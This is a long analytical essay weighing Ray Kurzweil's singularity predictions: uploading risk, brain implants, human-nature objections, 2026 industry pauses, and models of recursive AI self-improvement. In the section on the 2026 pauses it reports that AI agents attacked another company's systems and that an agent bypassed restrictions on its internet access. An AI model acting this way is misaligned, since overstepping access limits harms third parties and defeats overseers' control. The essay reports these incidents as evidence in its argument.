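To be worth the risk, life as an upload must be at least 11% better than biological life if the chance of survival is 90%, and at least twice as good if it is 50%.

The formula can also be used to object to Agar. If life as an upload is a million times better, a chance of survival slightly above one in a million is enough to justify uploading. Agar can reply that a millionfold gain in intelligence is not a millionfold gain for the person choosing, whose friends and projects are human. This reply seems right about intelligence, but a much longer life would be a real gain for almost anyone.

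The wager gives a dying person little reason to refuse uploading, because for that person B is close to zero. It works only where medicine offers a good alternative. According to *We Are the Borg*, science writer Sam Kean's review in The American Scholar, Kurzweil predicts that people will largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. If he is right, they will have that alternative before the Singularity, so Kurzweil's own forecast strengthens the case against uploading.

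A supporter could also recommend replacing the brain in small steps, each with a negligible risk, but these risks accumulate. If each of a thousand steps carries an independent 0.1% chance of ending the person, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Parfit's reply does not depend on this calculation, because someone who regards a copy as nearly as good as survival has much less to lose.

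None of this is a reason to refuse an extension that leaves the living brain intact. The surgery has ordinary medical risks, but whether the patient survives it doesn't depend on which theory of personal identity is correct.

### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. He thinks nanobots could make the connection without surgery by traveling through the bloodstream to the upper layers of the neocortex. In an essay in the anniversary set, he explained that he wanted artificial intelligence at billions of places in the brain, rather than "just having one thin pipe" between brain and machine.

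The devices that people actually have are for treating disability. Cochlear implants are common, while the others in the table are experimental.

| Device | Electrodes | People | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implants | 12 to 24 | Over 1 million | Hearing |
| Synchron's Stentrode, placed in a blood vessel | 16 | 10 in its first trials | Operating a computer with simple commands |
| Speech implant at the University of California, Davis | 256 | 1 in the 2024 report | Turning attempted speech into words |
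| Neuralink's implant | 1,024 | 21 by January 2026 | Mainly controlling computers despite paralysis |

The man with the speech implant had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease, and the implant let him talk through a computer at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct. But these implants transmit information slowly. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimate that nearly everything people do, including speaking and typing, carries only about 10 bits a second. An implant that only matches a healthy hand would therefore add almost nothing to what a healthy person can do, though it helps a paralysed person a great deal.

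Most of the experimental devices also only read from the brain. A merger would require writing detailed information into it, and so far researchers have produced little more than simple sensations, such as touches on a hand or spots of light. Kean doubts that writing more would help, because AI systems process information so differently from brains that joining them might produce "an incoherent jumble". Cochlear implants partly answer this objection, since many patients learn to understand speech from them within months even though their signals are nothing like those of a healthy ear. But learning to hear through 22 electrodes is a much smaller task than learning to think with a data centre.

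The number of electrodes has grown slowly. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand channels to a million would take about 70 years. Reaching a million by the end of 2039 would require doubling every sixteen months, the same rate Kurzweil's latest estimate gives for the price-performance of computing. Even a million channels would be only one for every 16,000 neurons in the cortex. Kurzweil also wrote in the anniversary essay that cochlear implants with a thousand points of frequency resolution were just coming out, but today's implants have at most a couple of dozen electrodes.

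The number of Neuralink patients has grown much faster, but this growth is a poor guide to how widely implants will spread. It went from one in January 2024 to 21 two years later, doubling every five and a half months. At that rate, everyone on Earth would have an implant by 2039. However, any new product grows quickly from one customer, and these patients accepted brain surgery because they were paralysed.

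AI could speed up the research, and a method that reached many neurons without surgery would make these trends irrelevant. But nobody has put a working nanobot of the kind Kurzweil describes into a human brain, and any such device would have to pass years of safety trials. A link that lets some healthy people send simple commands to a computer is plausible by the late 2030s, but Kurzweil's prediction that thinking will be "largely nonbiological" by then is very unlikely to come true.

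### What is left of the merger

The objections about personal identity do not affect I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. They also do little to undermine Kurzweil's broader 2005 definition of the singularity, because technology could transform the lives of people who remain entirely biological.

Kurzweil's 2024 definition is more open to objection, but mainly on engineering grounds. A person could probably survive an extension of the brain under any of the accounts of identity considered here. Nobody has shown that engineers can build a link with enough capacity by 2045, or that simulated neurons would add to a person's consciousness as well as their abilities.

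The philosophical objections most damage the promise of outliving the body, and extending the mind with artificial parts would eventually raise the same problem. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. When an extended woman's brain finally died, he could say that she had lost only a small fraction of herself. An animalist would say that she had died and left behind software with her memories. The software would presumably say that she had survived, but it would say this even if she had not.

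## Whether human wants and limits would prevent it

Kurzweil's fifth premise is that if engineers build a safe, fast link between brains and computers, people will want to use it and nobody will stop them. Critics of this premise usually start from a theory of human nature and argue that the Singularity would destroy something a good human life depends on.

### Three theories of human nature

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks that human nature is fixed and that human dignity rests on it. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than upbringing. He argues that if we ignore everything that varies between people, such as skin colour, talent and class, an essential human quality remains, which he calls Factor X. Everyone has it, so everyone deserves the same basic respect.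 Factor X is the way reason, language and emotion combine in a person. Fukuyama fears that engineers who enhance one part will upset the combination, and that people with different natures will stop treating each other as equals.

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, shares this concern for dignity but relies more on intuition. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, he argued that revulsion can express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. In a 2001 essay on immortality, he argued that death makes people take life seriously, since someone with unlimited time has little reason to start anything today, and that people who cannot die cannot show courage by risking death.

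Revulsion has a mixed record as a guide. Kass opposed in vitro fertilisation in the early 1970s, but parents have since had more than ten million children that way without any obvious loss of dignity.

In *Marxist Transhumanism?*, Noonan (2021) bases his account of human nature on needs. Following Marx's early writings, he describes people as both active and dependent. They invent things and change how they live, but they also get sick and die, and they need food, care and company that they cannot supply alone. Noonan thinks these needs tie people together. A parent gives up sleep to care for a sick child, for example, and such demands are part of the bond between them. A being that could create whatever it imagined would need nobody, so Noonan calls the goal of transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits through technology) "tantamount to euthanasia".

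This describes a mind without needs, but the merged people Kurzweil predicts would still want energy and computing power. Both would stay scarce, and people would depend on others to get them. If they only extended their brains, they would also keep their bodies. Noonan accepts technology that leaves people's organic needs intact, so his objection applies mainly to people who give up their bodies altogether.

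Kurzweil has a theory of human nature too. He says that the essence of being human is "our ability to reach beyond our limitations", in a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in its essay on *Transcend*, a health manual he wrote with Terry Grossman. On this view, a person who merged with a machine would be doing what people have always done.

The reviewer replies that people can exceed their limits in many directions, and that Kurzweil's theory includes no guidance on which to choose. Nietzsche thought that a morality of compassion needlessly limits human development. To reject that idea, Kurzweil would need an account of what is good for people, and any plausible account would include the frailties that compassion responds to. Kurzweil could answer that he values love and beauty as well as intelligence. But then he would be judging the future by those values, and the fact that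 people like to exceed their limits would not be enough to show that a future is good.

### Giving up ageing

The futurist John Smart, writing in The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), thought Kurzweil too optimistic about how far biotechnology could improve people. But suppose doctors could stop ageing with a yearly injection. If everyone then kept the death rate of a healthy young adult, roughly one in a thousand a year, the average person would live about a thousand years.

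Fukuyama would object that a society needs its generations to replace each other, because otherwise a professor or a dictator could hold the same job for centuries. Kass would expect people to waste their extra time. But neither predicts that people will refuse a life-extending injection. Both wrote because they feared people would accept it, which is why Fukuyama wanted governments to regulate biotechnology.

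Noonan comes closer to predicting that people will limit their own lifespans. He doesn't object to vaccines or longer lives and sets no maximum age, but he thinks that in a just society people would eventually decide they had had enough and make room for new generations. Kurzweil expects people, including his critics, to accept longer lives. In *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, Kurzweil (2006) told Eckersley that Eckersley would probably take up life extension himself, and that he hoped so because they could then continue the argument for another century.

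In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would have treatments to slow ageing and live to 120 or beyond. Of these, 56% said no, but 68% thought most other people would say yes. This seems to support Noonan, but Pew asked about a whole lifespan, whereas people would choose each year whether to continue treatment. Someone who dislikes the idea of living for a thousand years may never reach a year in which they would rather die than be treated again.

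Even if Noonan is right, people would stop taking the injection at different times. If 1% of those still taking it decided each year that they had had enough, about half of the original group would still be taking it after 68 years. His theory may describe how long people would want to live, but it is no reason to think the treatment would never arrive.

### From "it would be bad" to "it will not happen"

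An argument that the Singularity would be bad becomes an argument that it will not happen only with further premises:

1. The Singularity would destroy something essential to a good human life.
2. Most people will see this and not want to take part.
3. They will refuse even when refusing costs them something.
4. Those who refuse can stop everyone else, or there are enough of them that it does not matter what everyone else does.
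5. So the Singularity will not arrive.

Fukuyama, Kass and Noonan defend the first premise. Noonan accepts that superintelligence is possible and asks separately whether it is desirable. He expects it to take longer than decades, and probably longer than centuries, but he gives no calculation, and recent progress in AI makes his estimate look much too long.

The number of people who have to refuse depends on what they are trying to prevent. A few companies could produce an intelligence explosion while everyone else objected. If ten companies could do it and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty companies, it falls to 12%. A law that binds all of them works much better than general reluctance, because their decisions are then no longer independent.

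Unlike an intelligence explosion, a merger with machines is something each person can refuse. If 80% of people don't want artificial neurons, they can stay as they are without a treaty. Widespread aversion is therefore a stronger objection to Kurzweil's Singularity than to an intelligence explosion, provided that people can refuse without putting themselves at too great a disadvantage.

### What people tell pollsters

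The Australian researcher Richard Eckersley defended the second premise with surveys. In *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (The Futurist, 2006), he wrote that when he asked audiences whether Kurzweil's kind of future inspired them, almost nobody said yes. In his surveys over the previous decade, only one-fifth to one-quarter of young people believed in the sort of technical fixes to human problems that Kurzweil favours. About three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature.

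Eckersley soon added that almost 70% of the young people also said science and technology offered the best hope of meeting the challenges ahead, which makes their view look less like rejection. They worried about who would control the technology, and were nearly twice as likely to expect governments to use it to watch people as to expect it to strengthen democracy.

One study he has described in detail took place in 1995 for the Australian Science, Technology and Engineering Council. In *Future Visions, Social Realities, and Private Lives*, Eckersley (2002) explains that it combined a national poll of 800 people aged 15 to 24 with eight workshops for 150 people, most of them of similar age. The poll offered pairs of statements:

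| Question | More popular answer | Less popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| The world in the twenty-first century | Heading for crisis and trouble: 55% | A new age of peace and prosperity through technology and growth: 41% |
| The Australia they expected in 2010 | Fast-paced, competitive and focused on wealth: 63% | Not reported |
| The Australia they preferred in 2010 | Greener, more stable and cooperative: 81% | Not reported |

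A random sample of 800 has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone does not explain these results. The wording is a bigger problem, because none of the questions mentioned merging with a machine and each answer combined several things. A person who chose the greener society may have wanted stronger families or less inequality and had no opinion about technology. Eckersley notes in *Dreams and expectations* that the study was partly a test of whether such scenarios were useful for research.

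Since 63% of the young people expected the competitive society and 81% preferred the greener one, at least 44% must have expected the first while preferring the second. Eckersley observed that young people seemed to be adopting attitudes suited to the world they expected, such as self-reliance and mistrust, instead of those needed to create the world they wanted. This supports the argument's second premise, that people dislike the future on offer, but is evidence against the third, that they will refuse it. He also cites a 1988 survey in which only 15% of people who were worried about humanity's future said the worry reduced their enjoyment of life "quite a lot" or "very much", which leaves most of them with little personal reason to make sacrifices.

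More recent polls are also mixed. ANU's *Australians think science has made life easier* (2017) reports that 90% of Australians held that view, although around half thought science had made life change too fast. *Australian Gen Z feel less connected using AI tools* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of over 2,000 people aged 18 to 28 in Australia, the United States and Britain. AI tools made 31% of the Australians feel less connected to other people. But the overall effect on connection was negative only in Australia, so Eckersley's finding about alienation may not apply everywhere.

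In November 2021, Pew asked over 10,000 American adults more directly about enhancement. Of these, 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster would be bad for society, while 13% thought it would be good. Only about 20% said they would want such a chip themselves. A 2025 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for that position, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

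Kurzweil's reply to Eckersley did not discuss the surveys. He argued that the telephone and the internet bring people together, and that life before modern technology was short and miserable. He exaggerated when he said that, even ignoring infant mortality, people typically died in their thirties, as Mozart and Schubert did. An English adult of that time could expect to live to about sixty. Eckersley's argument that early humans were happy is also weak. He thought it made no evolutionary sense for them to have lived in misery, but natural selection favours animals that reproduce, whether or not they are happy.

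### Small steps and competition

Kurzweil's stronger reply is that people will accept the Singularity gradually, adopting one useful device after another, each of which will seem only a little stranger than the last. The Pew survey supports this. Although few people wanted a chip to think faster, about three-quarters favoured brain implants that would let paralysed people move, and almost two-thirds favoured implants to treat mental decline in old age. A person who receives an implant for failing memory at 70 may well keep it switched on if an update makes her memory better than it was at 30.

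This reply fits awkwardly with the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil estimates that the twentieth century's progress would have taken only 20 years at the rate of the year 2000. If that rate doubles every ten years, as he holds, the same amount of change would arrive every year by about 2043, and people would have little time to get used to each step. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess starts from Kurzweil's figures of 14 years for the next century's worth of progress and 7 for the one after. He keeps halving the interval until, within about 27 years, a century's progress takes eight hours. Repeated halving is faster than exponential growth, though, so the correct figure is closer to a year than to a day, which is still much too fast for gradual adoption.

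Kurzweil also argues that competition puts people who refuse implants at a disadvantage. Suppose two workers compete for the same jobs and each decides whether to get an implant. Each number is the value of an outcome to one worker, and the other worker faces the same choices.

| | The other worker refuses | The other worker gets an implant |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | 3 | 1 |
| You get an implant | 4 | 2 |

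You and the other worker each do better with an implant, whatever the other does, so you both get one and score 2. You would each have scored 3 if you had both refused. Most people could therefore sincerely dislike implants and have them anyway, just as many of Eckersley's respondents expected a society they did not want. The example also counts against Kurzweil's claim, quoted by Noonan, that a free market is the best environment "for technology to embody widespread human values", because here the market leads both workers to an outcome they would rather have avoided.

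Competition would push people to get brain implants only if the implants gave them an advantage. Today's implants offer healthy people almost none, and a headset or phone may provide most of the benefit without surgery. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect people to use AI, but not yet a reason to expect them to have it implanted.

### Whether a society can give up a technology

If individuals cannot refuse alone, they could ask governments to stop the technology for everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The New Atlantis reported that Kurzweil replied at a 2009 conference that this would sacrifice great benefits, that only totalitarian governments could enforce it, and that it would drive the technology underground. Kurzweil said that Aldous Huxley made the last two points in *Brave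 New World*, and the magazine's reporter suggested that he reread it. The government in the novel does suppress science, but it keeps people obedient with drugs and conditioning, so the novel is at least as much a warning about using technology as about giving it up.

Democracies have given up technologies. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Dozens of countries ban the cloning of human babies, and nobody has credibly produced one since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. These technologies were easier to give up than advanced AI would be, because Germany could get electricity from other sources and infertile couples had other treatments. Advanced AI might have no good substitute.

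Secrecy is another difficulty. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on advanced AI would fail because the research has many legitimate uses and is easy to hide. It is harder to hide now because the largest data centres use so much power. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the capacity of the largest at about 946 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Inspectors could find data centres of this size without monitoring personal computers, although cheaper computing would make their work more difficult every year.

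Kurzweil's alternative also requires a powerful state. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, he recommends regulation, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance. He recognises that this would have to be balanced against privacy. If a democracy can watch people closely enough to stop them misusing nanotechnology, it could presumably also enforce some limits on developing it.

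### The pauses of 2026

Several companies slowed down voluntarily in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, OpenAI paused much more of its work because an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in Anthropic's riskier training.

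These companies gave up time and probably money without a totalitarian state forcing them to, so Kurzweil's claim is too strong. But they paused because they could not control their systems reliably, not because they thought mortality gives life its meaning. Once engineers fix the controls, that reason disappears. Even if every company in the world stopped for a year, Kurzweil's date would only move from 2045 to about 2046.

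A longer slowdown would need agreement, and some industry leaders have asked for one. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Of these measures, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Evaluators may make development safer, but they do not by themselves slow it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though he had delayed one of Meta's models for safety reasons.

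Competition has already weakened one promise to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Google also announced a new leading model during OpenAI's September pause.

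Governments could remove this pressure by imposing limits on every company at once, but they have shown little interest in doing so. President Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and the accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about advanced AI, which any joint limit would require, but they have not agreed to slow down.

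As things stand, people's aversion is therefore unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion. A disaster could change that quickly, because governments that ignore polls may still respond to thousands of deaths.

### Purpose in evolution

Kurzweil is also confident in the Singularity because he regards it as the next stage in a process with a purpose. He writes that the universe has the same purpose as human lives, "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Darwin's theory dispenses with purpose in nature. Natural selection can make organisms simpler as well as more complex. Cave fish, for example, have lost the eyes their ancestors had. The reviewer adds that Kurzweil treats an increase in order as progress, which is a value judgement, and then makes such progress the purpose of human life, but neither step follows from biology.

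In *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, Jason Morgan (2025) finds similar language in Kurzweil's 2024 book. He quotes Kurzweil as saying that evolution "needed to devise a way" for brains to learn new behaviour faster, and as referring to "Whoever" designed the rules of the universe. Morgan, who believes that people have souls, takes the second remark to imply that a mind existed before any information did. Kurzweil could reasonably call both remarks figures of speech, since biologists often write about evolution as if it had intentions. His statements about the purpose of the universe are harder to read that way.

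Bess compares Kurzweil to Hegel and to the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who also saw history as moving towards a goal, like an acorn growing into an oak. Bess says nobody can test such a claim, because that would require seeing the whole of history from outside it. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's philosophy, but his predicted dates come from charts of computing power and would be the same without any cosmic purpose. Without that purpose, however, he can't justify calling the outcome our destiny, and Eckersley asked who ordained this future if it is preordained.

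Bess also thinks that Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic, and this criticism does bear on whether the Singularity will arrive. Human aggression and error could prevent it even if everybody wanted it. In October 1962, for example, Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to a nuclear war that neither wanted. If the risk of a war that destroyed advanced technology were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 2026 to 2045 would be 0.99^19, or about 83%. That is a serious danger, but at that rate war would probably not prevent the Singularity from arriving by 2045, as Kurzweil predicts.

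### Caplan's case for a constant human nature

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that people will change as much as futurists suppose. On Econlib, he criticized Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of emulated brains. Hanson argued that our descendants' habits and attitudes will probably differ from ours as much as ours differ from our ancestors'. Caplan answered that we differ little from our ancestors. He finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction, and ancient Roman historians easier to understand than modern ones.

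Literature is a biased sample, because readers forget the old books they can no longer understand. But Caplan is probably right that people have long felt the same ambition, jealousy, love and fear of death. This constancy would support Kurzweil's thesis in some ways, because people will still want treatments against death and any device that helps them compete for rank.

People may not want a thousandfold increase in intelligence for its own sake. Most people today do not spend their free time learning as much as they can, although knowledge has never been easier to get. They may prefer asking a machine questions to enhancing their brains so that they already know the answers.

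Caplan's evidence comes only from people with unaltered brains, so it cannot show that human nature would stay the same once engineers could change it. Another of his criticisms of Hanson suggests that human nature might change. He expects employers who could copy minds to choose humble workaholics with little personal life and make many copies of them. The typical mind would soon be very different from the typical person today, even though none of those workers would have changed.

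## A stronger case for a singularity and what it has to prove

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on Kurzweil's charts or on people merging with machines, so several objections to Kurzweil do not apply to it. Good gave the argument in a few lines. Philosophers and economists have since worked out its assumptions, and AI companies have begun to publish some of the data needed to test it.

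### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) rebuilt Good's argument in explicit steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once they have AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
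3. Once AI+ exists, it will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that no "defeater", such as a war or a ban, prevents it. Chalmers thought the hard part was finding the right software, so he did not rely on hardware trends. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, which now looks too cautious.

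Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside Searle's doubts about whether a computer understands anything.

The second premise depends on how people first make AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but just improving the method doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately wouldn't make the copy more intelligent than the original either. But today's AI systems come from learning algorithms, which engineers can usually improve, so this premise looks fairly safe.

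Most of the dispute is about the third premise. That premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

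Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied his argument, and Chalmers retold the parody in *The Singularity*, a later reply to 26 commentaries. If somebody trained a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, presumably because a pupil's brain can only learn so much. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ from teaching in this respect. He also says his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

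The argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. Without that link, machines could become extremely good at improving their own code without getting much better at anything else. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle.

### Defeaters and Prinz's reply

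A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters include deliberate prevention and a lack of interest in going further. An AI+ might have such motives too, since it could decide that building a more intelligent successor was not in its interest.

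Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed them at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that we can predict a defeater. He started from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which advanced civilisations would run so many simulated worlds that most beings like us would be living in one. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are simulating us. He argued that they would probably destroy us before we produced an AI++ that could threaten them.

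Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, as scientists' simulations do today, with researchers collecting statistics at the end. An unobserved simulated world would pose little danger to its creators, so they would have little reason to destroy it. Prinz's argument also requires that at least one civilisation reached superintelligence without anyone stopping it, and we cannot tell from the argument whether ours is one of those civilisations.

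Prinz also made the more ordinary point that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy us first. Chalmers accepted this, since he claimed only that superintelligence will come if no defeater prevents it. His conclusion is therefore weaker than a prediction. Suppose each of his three premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, and there is a 70% chance of no defeater. The argument then gives superintelligence a probability of only about 36%.

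### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. His target is what comes next. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines would keep getting more intelligent at an accelerating rate:

1. Sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
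2. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit, it still runs only ten times faster.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits, as they have for transistors.
5. Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains.

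He also warns about extending trends. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept growing as it had, but it is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad also has a good answer to the Turing example. The example describes one moment near the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns Turing's ability to design, which is not the same as intelligence. Some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

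His fifth reason has held up less well. He challenged supporters to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially and said nobody had. METR's time horizon is a reasonable candidate, since it rose more than 270-fold in about three years. But companies also greatly increased their spending on computing over those years, so the rise does not show that AI was improving itself.

The second reason is the most important, but harder discoveries do not by themselves rule out an explosion. Better machines could do more research, which might offset the difficulty. Thorstad does not estimate the numbers that determine which effect is stronger.

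### When research feeds on its own results

Suppose that every time the total amount of research doubles, the technology doubles r times:

technology = k × (total research)^r

where k is a constant. Each doubling of the technology then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Suppose also that the technology does the research, so that doubling it doubles the research done each month. The time needed for each doubling, compared with the previous one, is

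2^(1/r) / 2

This is below one when r is above one, so each doubling is quicker than the last and progress accelerates. When r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of the technology | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 21.7 months |
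| Fourth | 8.5 months | 29.3 months |
| Fifth | 7.6 months | 39.4 months |
| First ten together (about a thousandfold) | 6.3 years | 53.5 years |

If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the level of technology would become infinite after about nine years, so in practice r must fall at some point. If r is 0.7, progress never stops, but it soon becomes too slow to count as an explosion.

The best-known evidence on how much harder research gets is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth in a technology divided by the research effort behind it. For the US economy, it halves about every 13 years. In semiconductors, it fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies increased their research effort by about the same factor. Thorstad gives a similar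 example from medicine, where a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

Research productivity can fall even when r is far above one, and the semiconductor figure that Thorstad uses against the singularity is an example. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, which is about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistors per chip doubled about 21 times over the same period. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of transistors per chip, so r was about 5.

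Growth in chip performance nevertheless did not become explosive, because chips did not do the research, and doubling the transistors on a chip did not give its maker twice as many engineers. The value of r also depends heavily on what counts as technology. Suppose an economy's total factor productivity grows by 1% a year while its research productivity halves every 13 years. The economy has to double its research every 13 years to keep that growth steady, but its total factor productivity rises by only about 14% in that time, so r is about 0.2.

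Estimates for AI software fall both above and below one. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. The outcomes in that range run from progress that soon dies out to an explosion considerably faster than the one in the table.

### The strength of the feedback in 2026

AI systems do only part of the research that improves them, so the simple rule needs an adjustment. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition with three factors. AI progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing, when

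return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to algorithms > 1

The first factor is the return to research, r, where the technology being improved is algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when engineers can train an equally capable system with half as much computation. The second factor measures how much a more capable AI system adds to research, and the third measures how much improvements in algorithms add to the system's capabilities.

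Algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return to research about one. To measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double the amount of effective research, a gain of about 15% per point.

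They compare this threshold with reports from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if that is true, productivity rose only about 9% per point. The authors conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

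The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. Estimates of annual progress in algorithms range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold, partly because some cover only the main training stage and others cover the whole process. A METR survey of technical workers found a much smaller productivity gain from AI, between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. The table repeats the calculation for several combinations, keeping the original assumption that research inputs triple each year.

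| Annual progress in algorithms | Gain needed per ECI point | Feedback if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | Feedback if AI makes them twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only the most favourable combination passes one, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the figures are averages over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold in every row but the first, so the conclusion for 2026 could soon be out of date.

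The companies' other measures also suggest that the feedback is strengthening. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

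None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. The study of GitHub developers found that lines of code are a poor guide to finished work. OpenAI's figure measures the computing the company puts into research, not the results. If the extra computing does not make algorithms improve faster, the return to research has fallen. The comparison of decisions is better evidence, because people often say machines lack the skill to choose what to try next. But in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the original researchers rejected the AI agents' results.

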